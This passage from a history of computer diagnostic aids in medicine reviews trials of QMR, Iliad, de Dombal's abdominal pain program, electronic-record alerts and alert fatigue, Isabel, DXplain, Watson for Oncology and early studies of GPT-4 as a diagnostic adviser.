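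In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (1999), Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs had 108 physicians from across the United States, mostly internists and family doctors, use QMR on written cases. The researchers had graded the cases, which came in sets of eight, by difficulty and by how good QMR's information was likely to be. Each physician typed in the history, examination findings and basic laboratory results, and QMR returned a list of possible diagnoses.

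The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could provide more useful information. They were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when it was on the screen, and could pick it out even among irrelevant ones. Berner and colleagues concluded that QMR had reminded the physicians of diseases they already knew.

That conclusion is less secure because the trial had no group working without QMR, so it could not show how many of the correct answers the physicians would have reached alone. A patient with typical signs of a disease is easy for both a program and a doctor to diagnose. Grading the cases by difficulty reduces this problem but does not remove it.

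Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) made that comparison in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*. Charles Friedman, the first author, stated the "fundamental theorem" ten years later, and the trial comes close to testing it directly. Between 1995 and 1998 his team recruited 216 people at three universities, in Chicago, Ann Arbor and Chapel Hill. A third were faculty members in internal medicine, a third were senior residents, and a third were fourth-year medical students. Half used QMR, which then covered 623 diseases, and half used Iliad, which covered 920. None of the three universities had helped develop either program.

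The researchers prepared 36 difficult cases based on real patients and gave nine to each participant. After training on the program, participants read each case and wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses, then worked through the same case with the program and wrote a second list. The correct diagnosis was on the first list in 39.5% of cases and on the second in 45.4%.

That gain of about six percentage points is a net figure, since results improved in some consultations and worsened in others. The table shows all 1,935 consultations, a total that excludes one participant whose data the researchers lost.

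| | Correct diagnosis listed after | Correct diagnosis not listed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not listed before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

Participants gained the correct diagnosis twice as often as they lost it. After consulting the program, they added it to 20% of the lists that lacked it and dropped it from 15% of the lists that had it. Gains outnumbered losses mainly because the cases were so hard that most lists lacked the correct diagnosis to begin with. If the same rates applied to easier cases, doctors who could list the correct diagnosis more than about 56% of the time unaided would do worse with the program than without it. The rates would probably change, since doctors who are sure of a diagnosis are less likely to drop it. Even so, the figures are a reason to consult such a program when stuck rather than routinely.

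Students improved more than residents and faculty members, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. Berner and colleagues had recommended in 1994 that the programs be used by physicians who could tell good suggestions from bad, which students are less able to do. But students also have the most to gain from reminders, and that seems to have mattered more in this trial. Friedman and colleagues took the students' improvement as a sign that the programs might be useful in teaching.

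Everyone worked without the program first, so some of the improvement could have come from going over the case a second time. That alone should have helped both groups equally, but on a score for the quality of the whole list, QMR's users improved by 0.45 of a standard deviation and Iliad's by 0.20. This difference suggests that the second look was not the only cause. The size of the knowledge base does not explain QMR's lead, because Iliad covered 50% more diseases.

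The participants consulted the program on every case because the trial required it, so the results could not show whether they would have bothered during a clinic, with a patient waiting.

### De Dombal's program for abdominal pain

The strongest claims about patients came from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal had limited himself to diagnosing sudden, severe abdominal pain, a much smaller problem than all of internal medicine. A patient who arrives at hospital with such pain may need an operation within hours, or none at all. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a commentary on the project, lists the reasons the problem appeals to a programmer: such patients are common, a few diseases account for nearly all cases, doctors diagnose mostly from symptoms and physical signs, and the surgeon usually learns the correct diagnosis.

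In *R2D2*, an episode of a podcast on medical history, Rodman recounts how de Dombal's team first recorded 42 attributes of each of 600 patients, from which they could calculate probabilities. Of all the patients, 16% had appendicitis, but among those whose pain had begun in the lower right of the abdomen, 60% did. The program combined these frequencies using Bayes' rule, so it was a statistical program and not an expert system, though doctors were also meant to use it as an adviser.

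De Dombal also tested the program with doctors' estimates in place of counts from patients. He asked six trainees and six senior surgeons to estimate how strongly each attribute pointed to appendicitis and the other diseases. The program did far worse with their estimates than with the counts. When he showed the surgeons the real frequencies beside their own estimates, most kept their estimates. The program's poor results with estimates cast doubt on QMR's evoking strengths, which came mainly from the judgement of senior clinicians. But the Leeds program needed data from hundreds of patients to cover a handful of diseases, and nobody had comparable records for QMR's six hundred.

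The first trial ran for 18 months, to July 1972, and covered 552 patients. A surgeon examined the patient, filled in a standard form and decided on a plan before seeing the program's answer, which took between 30 seconds and 15 minutes to arrive by teletype. The program was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 81.2% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. The clinicians improved markedly during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons performed far fewer abdominal operations that turned out to be unnecessary. After the trial ended, both figures moved back towards their old levels.

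Rodman takes that relapse as evidence that the algorithm, and not merely taking part in a study, had caused the improvement. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because closing the trial ended not only the program's advice but also a routine in which surgeons wrote down a diagnosis and soon afterwards saw the program's. Advice that came after a diagnosis could not have improved it. If the surgeons' first diagnoses got better, they had learned something from earlier cases or from the form.

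### Sixteen thousand patients in eight hospitals

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) reported a much larger study in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, with more than 250 doctors at eight British hospitals. The researchers followed 4,075 patients before the hospitals got the program and 12,662 afterwards, each until discharge or death. The user was typically the most junior surgeon in the hospital. The program ran on small computers such as the Commodore PET and now compared each new patient with records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

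| Measure | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Decisions that dangerously delayed surgery or otherwise put life at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The first three rows are process measures and the last two are patient outcomes. The fall in perforations is the most persuasive result, because a burst appendix is dangerous and patients with appendicitis also reached the operating theatre sooner. Operations that found nothing requiring emergency surgery fell from 313 a year to 174, so surgeons did not reduce perforations by operating on everyone in doubt. At three hospitals with the computer in the emergency department, doctors also admitted a smaller share of these patients, 47%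 instead of 56%.

Deaths fell by 22%, according to the study's abstract, but there were few deaths, and a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.34), as Adams and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. They argue that the drop in dangerous decisions still means a lower risk for patients. This is reasonable, but they infer it from a measure of doctors' decisions, not of patients' outcomes.

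All of these results compare one period with another, so the effect of anything else that changed in the hospitals in the meantime would look like an effect of the system. The researchers thought it unreasonable to assign individual patients at random, because the system was meant to change how doctors worked, and doctors would apply what they learned from it with one patient to the next. They checked that the two periods had similar patients arriving at a similar rate. They could have assigned whole hospitals or groups of doctors at random, and in four of the hospitals they went some way towards this by dividing the doctors into groups.

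### The computer, the form or the feedback

Those groups matter because "the system" combined forms, a computer and feedback. Before consulting the computer, a doctor filled in a form that specified what to ask and examine. Some doctors also received feedback in regular reports on the accuracy of their diagnoses. In the four hospitals, 112 doctors were each in one of four groups: forms only, forms with the computer, forms with feedback, or all three.

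Before the trial, the first doctor's diagnosis was correct in 45.7% of cases. This rose to 56.7% with a paper form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged 68% or more. More than half of the improvement from the form and computer together was therefore seen with the form alone. In a statistical analysis, the form and the computer made contributions of about equal size, both significant.

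A form could have this much effect partly by reminding doctors what to ask. A junior doctor working at night may forget to ask where the pain began, and the form has a space for the answer. It also seems to have discouraged doctors from putting off the decision. The share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Since the study counted a blank as an error, some of the rise in accuracy came from doctors being more willing to commit to a diagnosis.

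Graham Sutton, the program's most severe critic, reviewed the field in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) and accused its studies of poor design, bias, selective reporting and "statistical naivety". He accepted that patients had done better where hospitals introduced the system, but he attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some to the feedback. He thought researchers should keep both and drop the computer. He also observed that few hospitals still used the program.

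Sutton had tested the program's own accuracy at three Scottish hospitals. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports that over 6,962 cases the program was right 48 to 59% of the time and an amended version 56 to 62%, while the clinicians were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

The Scottish figures rule out the idea, suggested by the first Leeds trial, that the program was generally better than doctors at diagnosis. It could still have been useful as an adviser, because in the eight-hospital study doctors with the form and the computer did better than doctors with the form alone. That comparison is the best evidence for the computer, although it comes from the group that built the program and analysed the data.

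De Dombal's next study, *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991), compared three kinds of help for inexperienced doctors at a London hospital and a Yorkshire one, with 12,506 patients in all. Some doctors used only the forms, some also had the computer's advice on each patient, and some used the forms and had studied with a computer teaching package. Doctors who had advice on each patient did better than those with the forms alone, which counts against Sutton. But those who had studied with the teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice.

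If that is right, the computer's knowledge could help doctors without a computer at the bedside. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that the finding might appeal to people who were apprehensive about diagnostic computers in the clinic. The finding also fits the 1972 trial, in which surgeons improved although the program's answer came too late to influence their first opinion.

Hospitals had trouble keeping the program in use even when they wanted it. During the eight-hospital study, doctors who were supposed to obtain the computer's advice did so for about three-quarters of their patients, but they operated it themselves for only 44.5%, and a research assistant ran it for many of the others. In a survey afterwards, 94% of respondents wanted the program more widely available, but nearly a third complained that it took too long when they were busy.

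In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England tried the program. Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, found that only two were still using it routinely after a year. They interviewed the people responsible and found three main obstacles: senior doctors did not support it, junior doctors disliked it, and there were too few clerical staff. The staff shortage mattered because research assistants had done a lot of work in the earlier study, so a hospital that installed the software without an assistant was not reproducing what the study had tested.

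### What became of QMR

QMR's developers had met the same difficulty with a friendlier audience. Before anyone thought of selling the program, they demonstrated it at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. The sessions were popular enough that the College let them give free copies to doctors who signed up for a tutorial of three half-days.

The tutorials showed that most people badly misjudged QMR. According to Miller, doctors expected functions it did not have and had never imagined some of those it did. Even very capable clinicians could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture with a demonstration. They had to sit at the keyboard with an experienced user beside them and type in problems of their own. Doctors who did not do this rarely kept using the program.

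Fred Masarie left the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 and started a company to market QMR. A year or two later the company was bought by First DataBank, a Hearst Corporation subsidiary that sold drug information. The university kept the rights to the knowledge base and programs and licensed them. By the mid-1990s the desktop version cost $495. *Software Reviews* (1997) rated it "marginal to good". But Friedman and colleagues, who were testing almost the same version at the time, later found that it helped more than Iliad did. *Quick Medical Reference (QMR) 100LX*, a listing for a palmtop edition, gives a price of $645, with annual updates at $275.

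Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 nobody was selling the program. Miller hypothesizes that First DataBank's customers never got enough training. This is consistent with what he saw at the tutorials, but he doesn't compare trained and untrained buyers. The explanation is also convenient for a designer, since it means the design was not at fault.

*Are Medical Decision Support Systems Helpful?* (Alper, 2006) gives a different insider's account. Alper was a practising internist whom First DataBank hired to supervise the researchers who maintained the knowledge base. He agrees that QMR was hard to learn, and says a doctor needed up to six months to become skilled at its more sophisticated operations, such as critiquing a diagnosis and comparing competing diseases. These operations set QMR apart from INTERNIST-1, and customers who never mastered them could use QMR only to produce a long list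 of possible diagnoses, which was slow.

But Alper thinks money mattered more. At its height QMR had several hundred subscribers. Students and trainee doctors at Pittsburgh had written the disease profiles for free, but a company had to pay for that work. If 500 subscribers had each bought the annual update at the palmtop price, they would have brought in $137,500 a year. First DataBank would have had to pay its researchers, programmers and customer support staff from that. Competitors added diseases faster. The company became unwilling to spend more on a product with uncertain prospects, and some faults in the software went uncorrected. The last update came out in 2001.

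First DataBank's president had bought QMR hoping to connect it to electronic medical records so that it could generate diagnoses automatically, but few doctors had such records at the time. Alper recalls two enthusiasts who found their own ways to avoid the work of data entry. One had patients fill in questionnaires in the waiting room, which he could analyse later if he needed to. The other wrote his own record system and built QMR into it.

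## Decision support in everyday practice after 2000

The two QMR enthusiasts in Alper's account had to invent their own ways of avoiding data entry. A decade or so later, most hospitals held the data on a computer. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) report in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* that fewer than 10% of US hospitals had electronic records in 2008. By 2015, after a 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt them, 75% had at least a basic system. Clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient, could now run inside the record. Most of it did not attempt diagnosis.

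### Advice inside the record

If a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, a decision support program compares the order with the recorded allergies and displays a warning before the order reaches the pharmacy. The doctor can cancel the order, pick another drug, or go ahead, perhaps giving a reason. Reminders respond to something missing, such as an overdue vaccination. Order checks compare a request for a procedure, such as a CT scan, with guidelines on when it is worthwhile.

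The principle behind these tools predates 2000. Clement McDonald, a physician in Indiana, was testing computer reminders in the 1970s, and in 1984 he published a trial that used more than 1,000 rules. Electronic records made the method easy to spread.

The method suited an advisory role better than INTERNIST-1 or QMR had. The doctor types nothing extra, because the program reads the age, drugs and test results already on file. An alert only has to check the doctor's plan, not create one. Checking an order against an allergy list, for example, doesn't require ranking 600 diseases, and the doctor can verify the answer in seconds. The advice also arrives while the doctor is deciding, not an hour later.

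Doctors could also use QMR to critique their ideas, but only when they chose to. An alert interrupts people who did not ask for help and usually do not need it. The doctor still makes the decision but no longer chooses when to consult the program.

### What the reviews found

In *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials published up to September 2004. They included only trials of advisory systems, in which a practitioner reviewed the program's advice before acting. They counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured improved significantly.

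| Kind of program | Trials that measured clinicians' performance | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders for preventive care | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Management of a known disease | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| Diagnosis | 10 | 4 (40%) |

Diagnostic programs did worst, succeeding in only four of ten trials, all on narrow tasks. Two helped emergency doctors judge whether a patient's heart was short of blood, and reduced unnecessary admissions by 15%. Another increased screening for mood disorders in a clinic for post-traumatic stress. The fourth shortened the time to diagnose a blocked bowel from 16 hours to one. A 1975 program for children admitted without a clear diagnosis, the closest of the ten to INTERNIST-1's task, brought no improvement, and neither did a 1992 program for acute abdominal pain, de Dombal's subject. Ten trials are too few to rank types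 of program precisely, but they gave hospitals little reason to buy a general diagnostic adviser.

Programs that prompted the user automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for those the user had to open. This fits QMR's history, but the figures come from different trials of different programs, and reminders may be easier to get right than diagnoses. The gap was wider between trials run by a program's own developers, 74% of which succeeded, and trials run by outsiders, 28% of which did. Developers may give users better training and support, or they may design and report their trials more favourably. Either way, a hospital that buys a program should expect results closer to those in the outsiders' trials.

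Only seven of the 52 trials that recorded patient outcomes found an improvement. None found a reduction in deaths, but most were too small to detect one.

Kwan and colleagues pooled 122 trials of advice delivered inside the medical record, with 1.2 million patients and nearly 11,000 clinicians, to estimate how much it improved care. They left out stand-alone programs and specialised diagnostic systems, so their results don't cover tools like QMR. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In a typical control group 39% of patients received it, so the advice would raise that to about 45%.

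Gains varied widely between trials. A quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Gains were 4.8 points larger where clinicians had to record a reason for declining the advice, and 4.4 points larger where they could carry it out from the same screen.

Thirty of the trials also reported what happened to patients, such as whether their blood pressure reached its target or whether they developed a clot in the lung. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. Some of the gap between this figure and the improvement in care is unavoidable. If an alert raises the use of a drug by 5.8 points, and the drug prevents one heart attack for every 50 people who take it, the alert would prevent one heart attack among about 860 patients, an effect too small for an ordinary trial to detect. The alert may still be worthwhile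 if it costs little. If the recommended care has only a weak connection with health, the alert may not be worth the interruption.

Later evidence has changed the findings only slightly. ReachMD's *Digital Primary Care Tools Improve Patient Safety Measures* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 74 randomised primary care trials published up to June 2025, most of which included decision support. Results are given as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and larger numbers mean better care. The ratio for safer prescribing was 1.46, almost the same as the 1.43 that Kwan and colleagues had calculated for recommended care in general. The ratio for patient harm was 1.17, based on only 12 trials. If 10% of patients would otherwise have been harmed, a ratio of 1.17 would reduce that to about 8.7%. Small trials tended to report larger benefits, so the true effects may be smaller.

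The meta-analysis found its largest effect on prescribing, a ratio of 1.75, where clinicians received both decision support and regular reports on their own performance. De Dombal's hospitals had also done best when doctors received feedback as well as the computer's advice.

Pneumonia care is an exception to the weak results for patients. *Non-antimicrobial interventions in recovery from community-acquired pneumonia in adults* describes a trial that introduced decision support for emergency patients with pneumonia in stages across 16 US community hospitals. Patients received their first antibiotic sooner, and their odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review that puts the number of patients at 6,848, contrasts tools built into the clinical routine, like this one, with those that only deliver passive alerts. The advice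 also concerned decisions that can quickly affect survival. But because the tool was introduced in stages, patients treated with it tended to come later in the trial than those treated without it, so other changes in care over the same months could account for part of the difference.

Checks on scan orders have had less effect. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* cites one randomised trial in which the share of CT and MRI orders that were appropriate rose from 77.0% to 80.1%, but the total number of these scans did not change significantly. Another trial found no significant effect on inappropriate requests.

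### Overrides and alert fatigue

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, collected 55 trials that recorded how often clinicians used a system they were free to ignore. On average, clinicians used it on 34% of the occasions when they could have. In trials that counted single events, such as responses to individual alerts, the figure was 26%. A third of clinicians never tried the system. Actual use may be lower, because only 12% of otherwise eligible trials reported use, and teams that found low use had less reason to publish it.

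Clinicians are often right to dismiss an alert. In a study published in 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 medication alerts shown to clinicians treating outpatients. The clinicians overrode 53% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed roughly one alert in four.

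The researchers judged 92% of allergy-warning overrides appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of advice about patients with poor kidney function. Allergy lists contain many old or mild reactions, and a patient may have taken the drug safely since. Kidney advice depends on a recent blood test that the doctor may not have looked at. A hospital therefore cannot tell from its overall override rate alone whether its doctors are careless or its alerts are bad.

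Clinicians who see many pointless alerts start to dismiss them unread, a problem called alert fatigue. Even a fairly accurate alert can cause this when the error it is meant to catch is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 drug orders are dangerous, and that an alert catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of safe orders. It will flag 9 dangerous orders and about 500 safe ones. Fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct, so a doctor who dismisses them all will usually be right but will let every dangerous order through.

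The hospital could make the alert more selective, so that it catches one fewer dangerous order but flags only 1% of safe ones. Doctors would then see fewer warnings and read a larger share of them. The shares that doctors read are assumptions.

| Per 10,000 orders | Sensitive alert | Selective alert |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Safe orders flagged | 500 | 100 |
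| Share of warnings that are right | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Share of warnings that doctors read and act on correctly | 50% | 90% |
| Dangerous orders stopped, on average | 4.5 | 7.2 |

A less sensitive alert can stop more of the dangerous orders, because doctors start to ignore warnings when they see too many. But a supplier who worries about being blamed for a missed danger has a reason to make alerts more sensitive, since it looks like the doctor's fault if a warning appeared and was ignored.

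Fatigue also builds up across programs. A doctor may see warnings from a dozen rules in a morning, each of which seemed reasonable to its writers. Trials rarely measure this cumulative effect. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, examined 106 randomised trials of decision support in electronic health records. Alerts were used in 96 of them, and 80 of those alerts interrupted the user. Researchers measured alert fatigue or asked users about it in only 14 trials, and mentioned how many other decision support tools the hospital was running in only six. A trial of one new alert can therefore show a benefit without detecting that doctors now pay less attention to the old ones.

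Kwan and colleagues give an example of an alert aimed at the wrong problem. When a doctor orders a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a very sick patient, a window appears listing the drug's approved uses. The doctor already knows these uses and is afraid that the patient will get worse, but the alert does nothing about that fear.

### The programs that outlived QMR

General diagnostic programs remained available alongside the alerts, mostly as websites. Cahan and Cimino (2017), in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, note that narrow tools such as electrocardiogram interpreters had become ubiquitous, while general ones were still in limited routine use. They blame long lists of suggestions, gaps in the knowledge bases, poor fit with clinicians' work, and the same inability to handle time that had limited INTERNIST-1.

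DXplain, one of the four programs tested in 1994, is still in use, and it is the surviving program most like QMR. It came from Octo Barnett's laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by members of that laboratory, reports that DXplain now covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings. Users can click on any suggested diagnosis to see the findings that support it and others that would strengthen it, much as in QMR's critique. They still have to choose each finding from a fixed vocabulary.

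Feldman and colleagues tested DXplain on the 36 difficult cases that Friedman's team had used with QMR and Iliad in the 1990s. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis among its first 25 suggestions in 26 cases (72%) and among its first five in 14 (39%). Two language models from 2024 found somewhat fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of DXplain's misses came from individual entries in its knowledge base. In one case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the program counted that duration too heavily against the diagnosis.

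Preparation for this test also measured how much physicians differ in the findings they select, a difficulty that dates back to INTERNIST-1. Three physicians read each case and marked the findings relevant to the diagnosis. In a sample of the cases, all three agreed on only 20% of the findings that any of them had marked, and half were marked by just one physician. The output of such a program therefore depends heavily on who enters the findings. When the physicians marked every clinical finding, relevant or not, all three agreed on 91%. DXplain also did slightly better with the full set, 26 cases against 23, which supports letting the program read the record directly.

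Isabel, a British program, differs in letting users type a patient's symptoms in their own words. It then returns a list of diseases to consider. The program is named after Isabel Maude, a child whose doctors in 1999 missed a dangerous skin infection that had followed chickenpox. Her father helped to found the company behind it.

Doctors rarely used Isabel, even though entering a case was easy. In a British study published in 2006, Padmanabhan Ramnarayan and colleagues made it available to junior doctors in children's units at four hospitals. The doctors used it in about 600 of 9,000 patient assessments, or 7%, and examined its advice in 177, or 2%. A consultation typically took less than two minutes, compared with an hour for INTERNIST-1, so the time required cannot fully explain why doctors made little use of such programs. Doctors have to suspect that a diagnosis might be wrong before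 they look for help, and those who have missed something often feel no doubt. Automatic alerts avoid this problem, but nobody had a diagnostic program accurate enough to justify interrupting doctors about every patient.

### Fewer errors on written cases

Doctors who consult a diagnostic program can benefit from it, at least in tests. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, Segal, Athreya and colleagues (2016) tested SimulConsult, a Bayesian program that then covered 5,405 diseases. Its disease profiles record the age at which each finding appears and, where relevant, disappears, so it has some of the information about timing that INTERNIST-1 and QMR lacked.

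The test covered children's joint and immune diseases, for which specialists are scarce. Twenty-six clinicians read eight written cases based on real patients. They could first consult books and the web, and spent almost nine minutes a case doing so before listing their diagnoses. They then used SimulConsult for about eleven minutes and listed their diagnoses again. A list counted as an error if it contained neither the correct diagnosis nor its general category.

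The share of lists with errors fell from 28% to 15%. The clinicians corrected 33 errors and introduced seven new ones, or nearly five corrections for every new error, compared with two gains for every loss in Friedman's trial of QMR and Iliad. Their lists also shrank from an average of 4.6 diseases to 3.5, so the improvement did not come from naming more possibilities.

Emergency physicians gained most, with errors falling from 36% to 14%. The specialists already made few errors. General paediatricians corrected ten errors but added five, and two senior members of the group made no successful changes. In the cases with new errors, users had left out or misread findings, omitted their age of onset, or rejected a diagnosis the program had ranked highly.

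As in Friedman's trial, a second look at each case may account for some of the gain, although these clinicians had already had time to research the cases. The first author worked for the company that makes SimulConsult. A specialist who knew which details to include had summarised each of the eight cases in about 300 words, whereas a doctor in a clinic would have had to find those details.

### Isabel in four emergency departments

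Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested a general diagnostic program in a trial with real patients, which QMR never had. They chose Isabel because a 2016 review had found its suggestions the most accurate of the programs then tested. From June 2022 to June 2023, four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel, in random order. The patients had abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness, all of which have many possible causes.

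The researchers designed the trial to give Isabel a good chance. They required doctors to use it, because earlier studies had shown that few would choose to. A nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom in advance. The junior doctor took the history, examined the patient, added the other relevant symptoms and signs, and read Isabel's suggestions before ordering further tests. Nurses reminded doctors who forgot, and the doctors used Isabel for 93% of the patients for whom it was required.

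The main outcome was any sign within 14 days that the diagnosis might have been poor: a changed diagnosis, unplanned medical care, an unexpected move to intensive care, or death. This occurred in 100 of 559 patients in the Isabel group and 119 of 645 in the group without it, or 18% of each. Costs, time in the department and use of scans were also about the same.

The confidence interval includes a modest benefit, up to a fall from 18% to about 14%. The outcome was also an imprecise measure of diagnosis. When senior doctors reviewed the records of 50 patients with a warning sign, they found a missed chance to make the diagnosis in only 54%, so no diagnostic adviser could have prevented all of these events. Diagnoses changed later in 7% of patients with Isabel and 9% without it, a difference in Isabel's favor that could easily be due to chance. Unplanned care within a week was more common with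 Isabel, at 10% against 7%. With so many comparisons, neither result deserves much weight on its own.

Isabel is meant to make doctors consider more diseases. Yet 79% of patients in the Isabel group and 78% in the other group left the department with only one diagnosis on record. The doctors may have considered Isabel's suggestions and rightly dismissed them, or paid them little attention.

Hautz and colleagues think written cases exaggerate what such programs can do. A written case already contains all the relevant information, so a doctor can go wrong only in reasoning about it. In an emergency department, the doctor may never ask the decisive question, receives results one at a time, and looks after several patients amid interruptions. A list of diseases solves few of these problems. Senior doctors also discussed every patient with the junior doctor in both groups, and may already have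 caught the errors that Isabel would have caught. A doctor working alone might gain more, but nobody has shown this in a comparable trial.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM promoted Watson for Oncology far more heavily than anyone had promoted QMR or Isabel. The program took a cancer patient's details and sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. In 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it and that doctors outside the United States thought its advice biased towards American practice. In 2018 they reported that, according to internal IBM documents, its trainers had relied on small numbers of invented cases instead of real patients' records, and some of its recommendations were unsafe.

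Hospitals mostly evaluated Watson by how often it agreed with their own doctors. It did so for 93% of breast cancer patients at one Indian hospital, but only about 33% of the time in a test at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy it. These rates don't measure whether patients benefited. Doctors learned nothing new from Watson's agreement, and they had no evidence that its choice was better for the patient when it disagreed. IBM had published no trial that could have shown this. There is therefore little evidence that oncologists rejected good advice out of pride. Watson was expensive, often reflected another hospital's preferences, and had no demonstrated advantage for their patients. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

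## Language models as advisers to clinicians, 2023–2026

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read a case and answer in ordinary language. OpenAI brought LLMs to the general public with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. A doctor could paste in a page of notes and get a differential diagnosis, with reasons, in under a minute. Within a year, researchers were testing whether doctors diagnosed better with an LLM's help.

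### What a language model removes and what it adds

QMR's users had to describe a patient by choosing from a fixed list of more than 4,250 findings. An LLM accepts the doctor's own sentences, which can also give the order and timing of symptoms, details that QMR could barely record.

Nobody has to write disease profiles for an LLM, because it gets its medical knowledge from the text it is trained on. The expense of writing these profiles helped to end QMR. If a patient's notes are already in an electronic record, the software can send them to the model without extra typing.

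These changes matter most where doctors are scarce. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, note that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinical routine had limited the effect of rule-based programs in poorer countries. They add that LLMs have a new weakness, because most of their training text comes from rich countries and their advice may not suit the diseases, drugs and tests of a clinic in Nairobi.

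LLMs also sometimes make things up. A model may give a wrong dose or cite an article that does not exist, in the same fluent style as its correct answers. QMR's knowledge base could be wrong or out of date, but the program could only display what somebody had entered.

Errors are also harder to trace. A QMR user who doubted that Mallory bodies pointed to alcoholic hepatitis could look up the number in the profile, and the project had a record of the articles behind it. An LLM stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and a doctor can't read any of them as a statement about a disease. It will produce reasons and references on request, but these are also generated text that the doctor has to check. A 2026 study of physicians working with an LLM's help is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

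### What doctors use it for

Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) state in *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing* that two in three US physicians use healthcare AI. This agrees with a 2025 American Medical Association report of a survey in which 66% of physicians said they used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% the year before.

Much of this use is for paperwork. In the association's survey, 21% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 20% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. The survey counted all kinds of AI and did not measure how often doctors took its advice. If the sample was representative, more than 100,000 American doctors used AI to help with diagnosis, compared with QMR's several hundred subscribers at its height.

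### GPT-4 on the cases from 1994

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), shaped the debate. It used six of the 105 cases that Berner's team had used in 1994 to test QMR and its three competitors. Nobody had published those cases, so they could not have been in the model's training text. The researchers updated the laboratory values and replaced a few giveaway terms with plain descriptions.

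In late 2023, 50 physicians, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through as many of the cases as they could. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference work UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

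| Group | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, although that estimate is also imprecise (2 to 30).

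On the comparison in Friedman's inequality, physicians scored almost the same with the program as without it. Surprisingly, the program alone outscored the physicians who used it.

It is unclear why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The physicians had not been trained to use the model, whereas the researchers had refined the instructions they gave it for the solo test.

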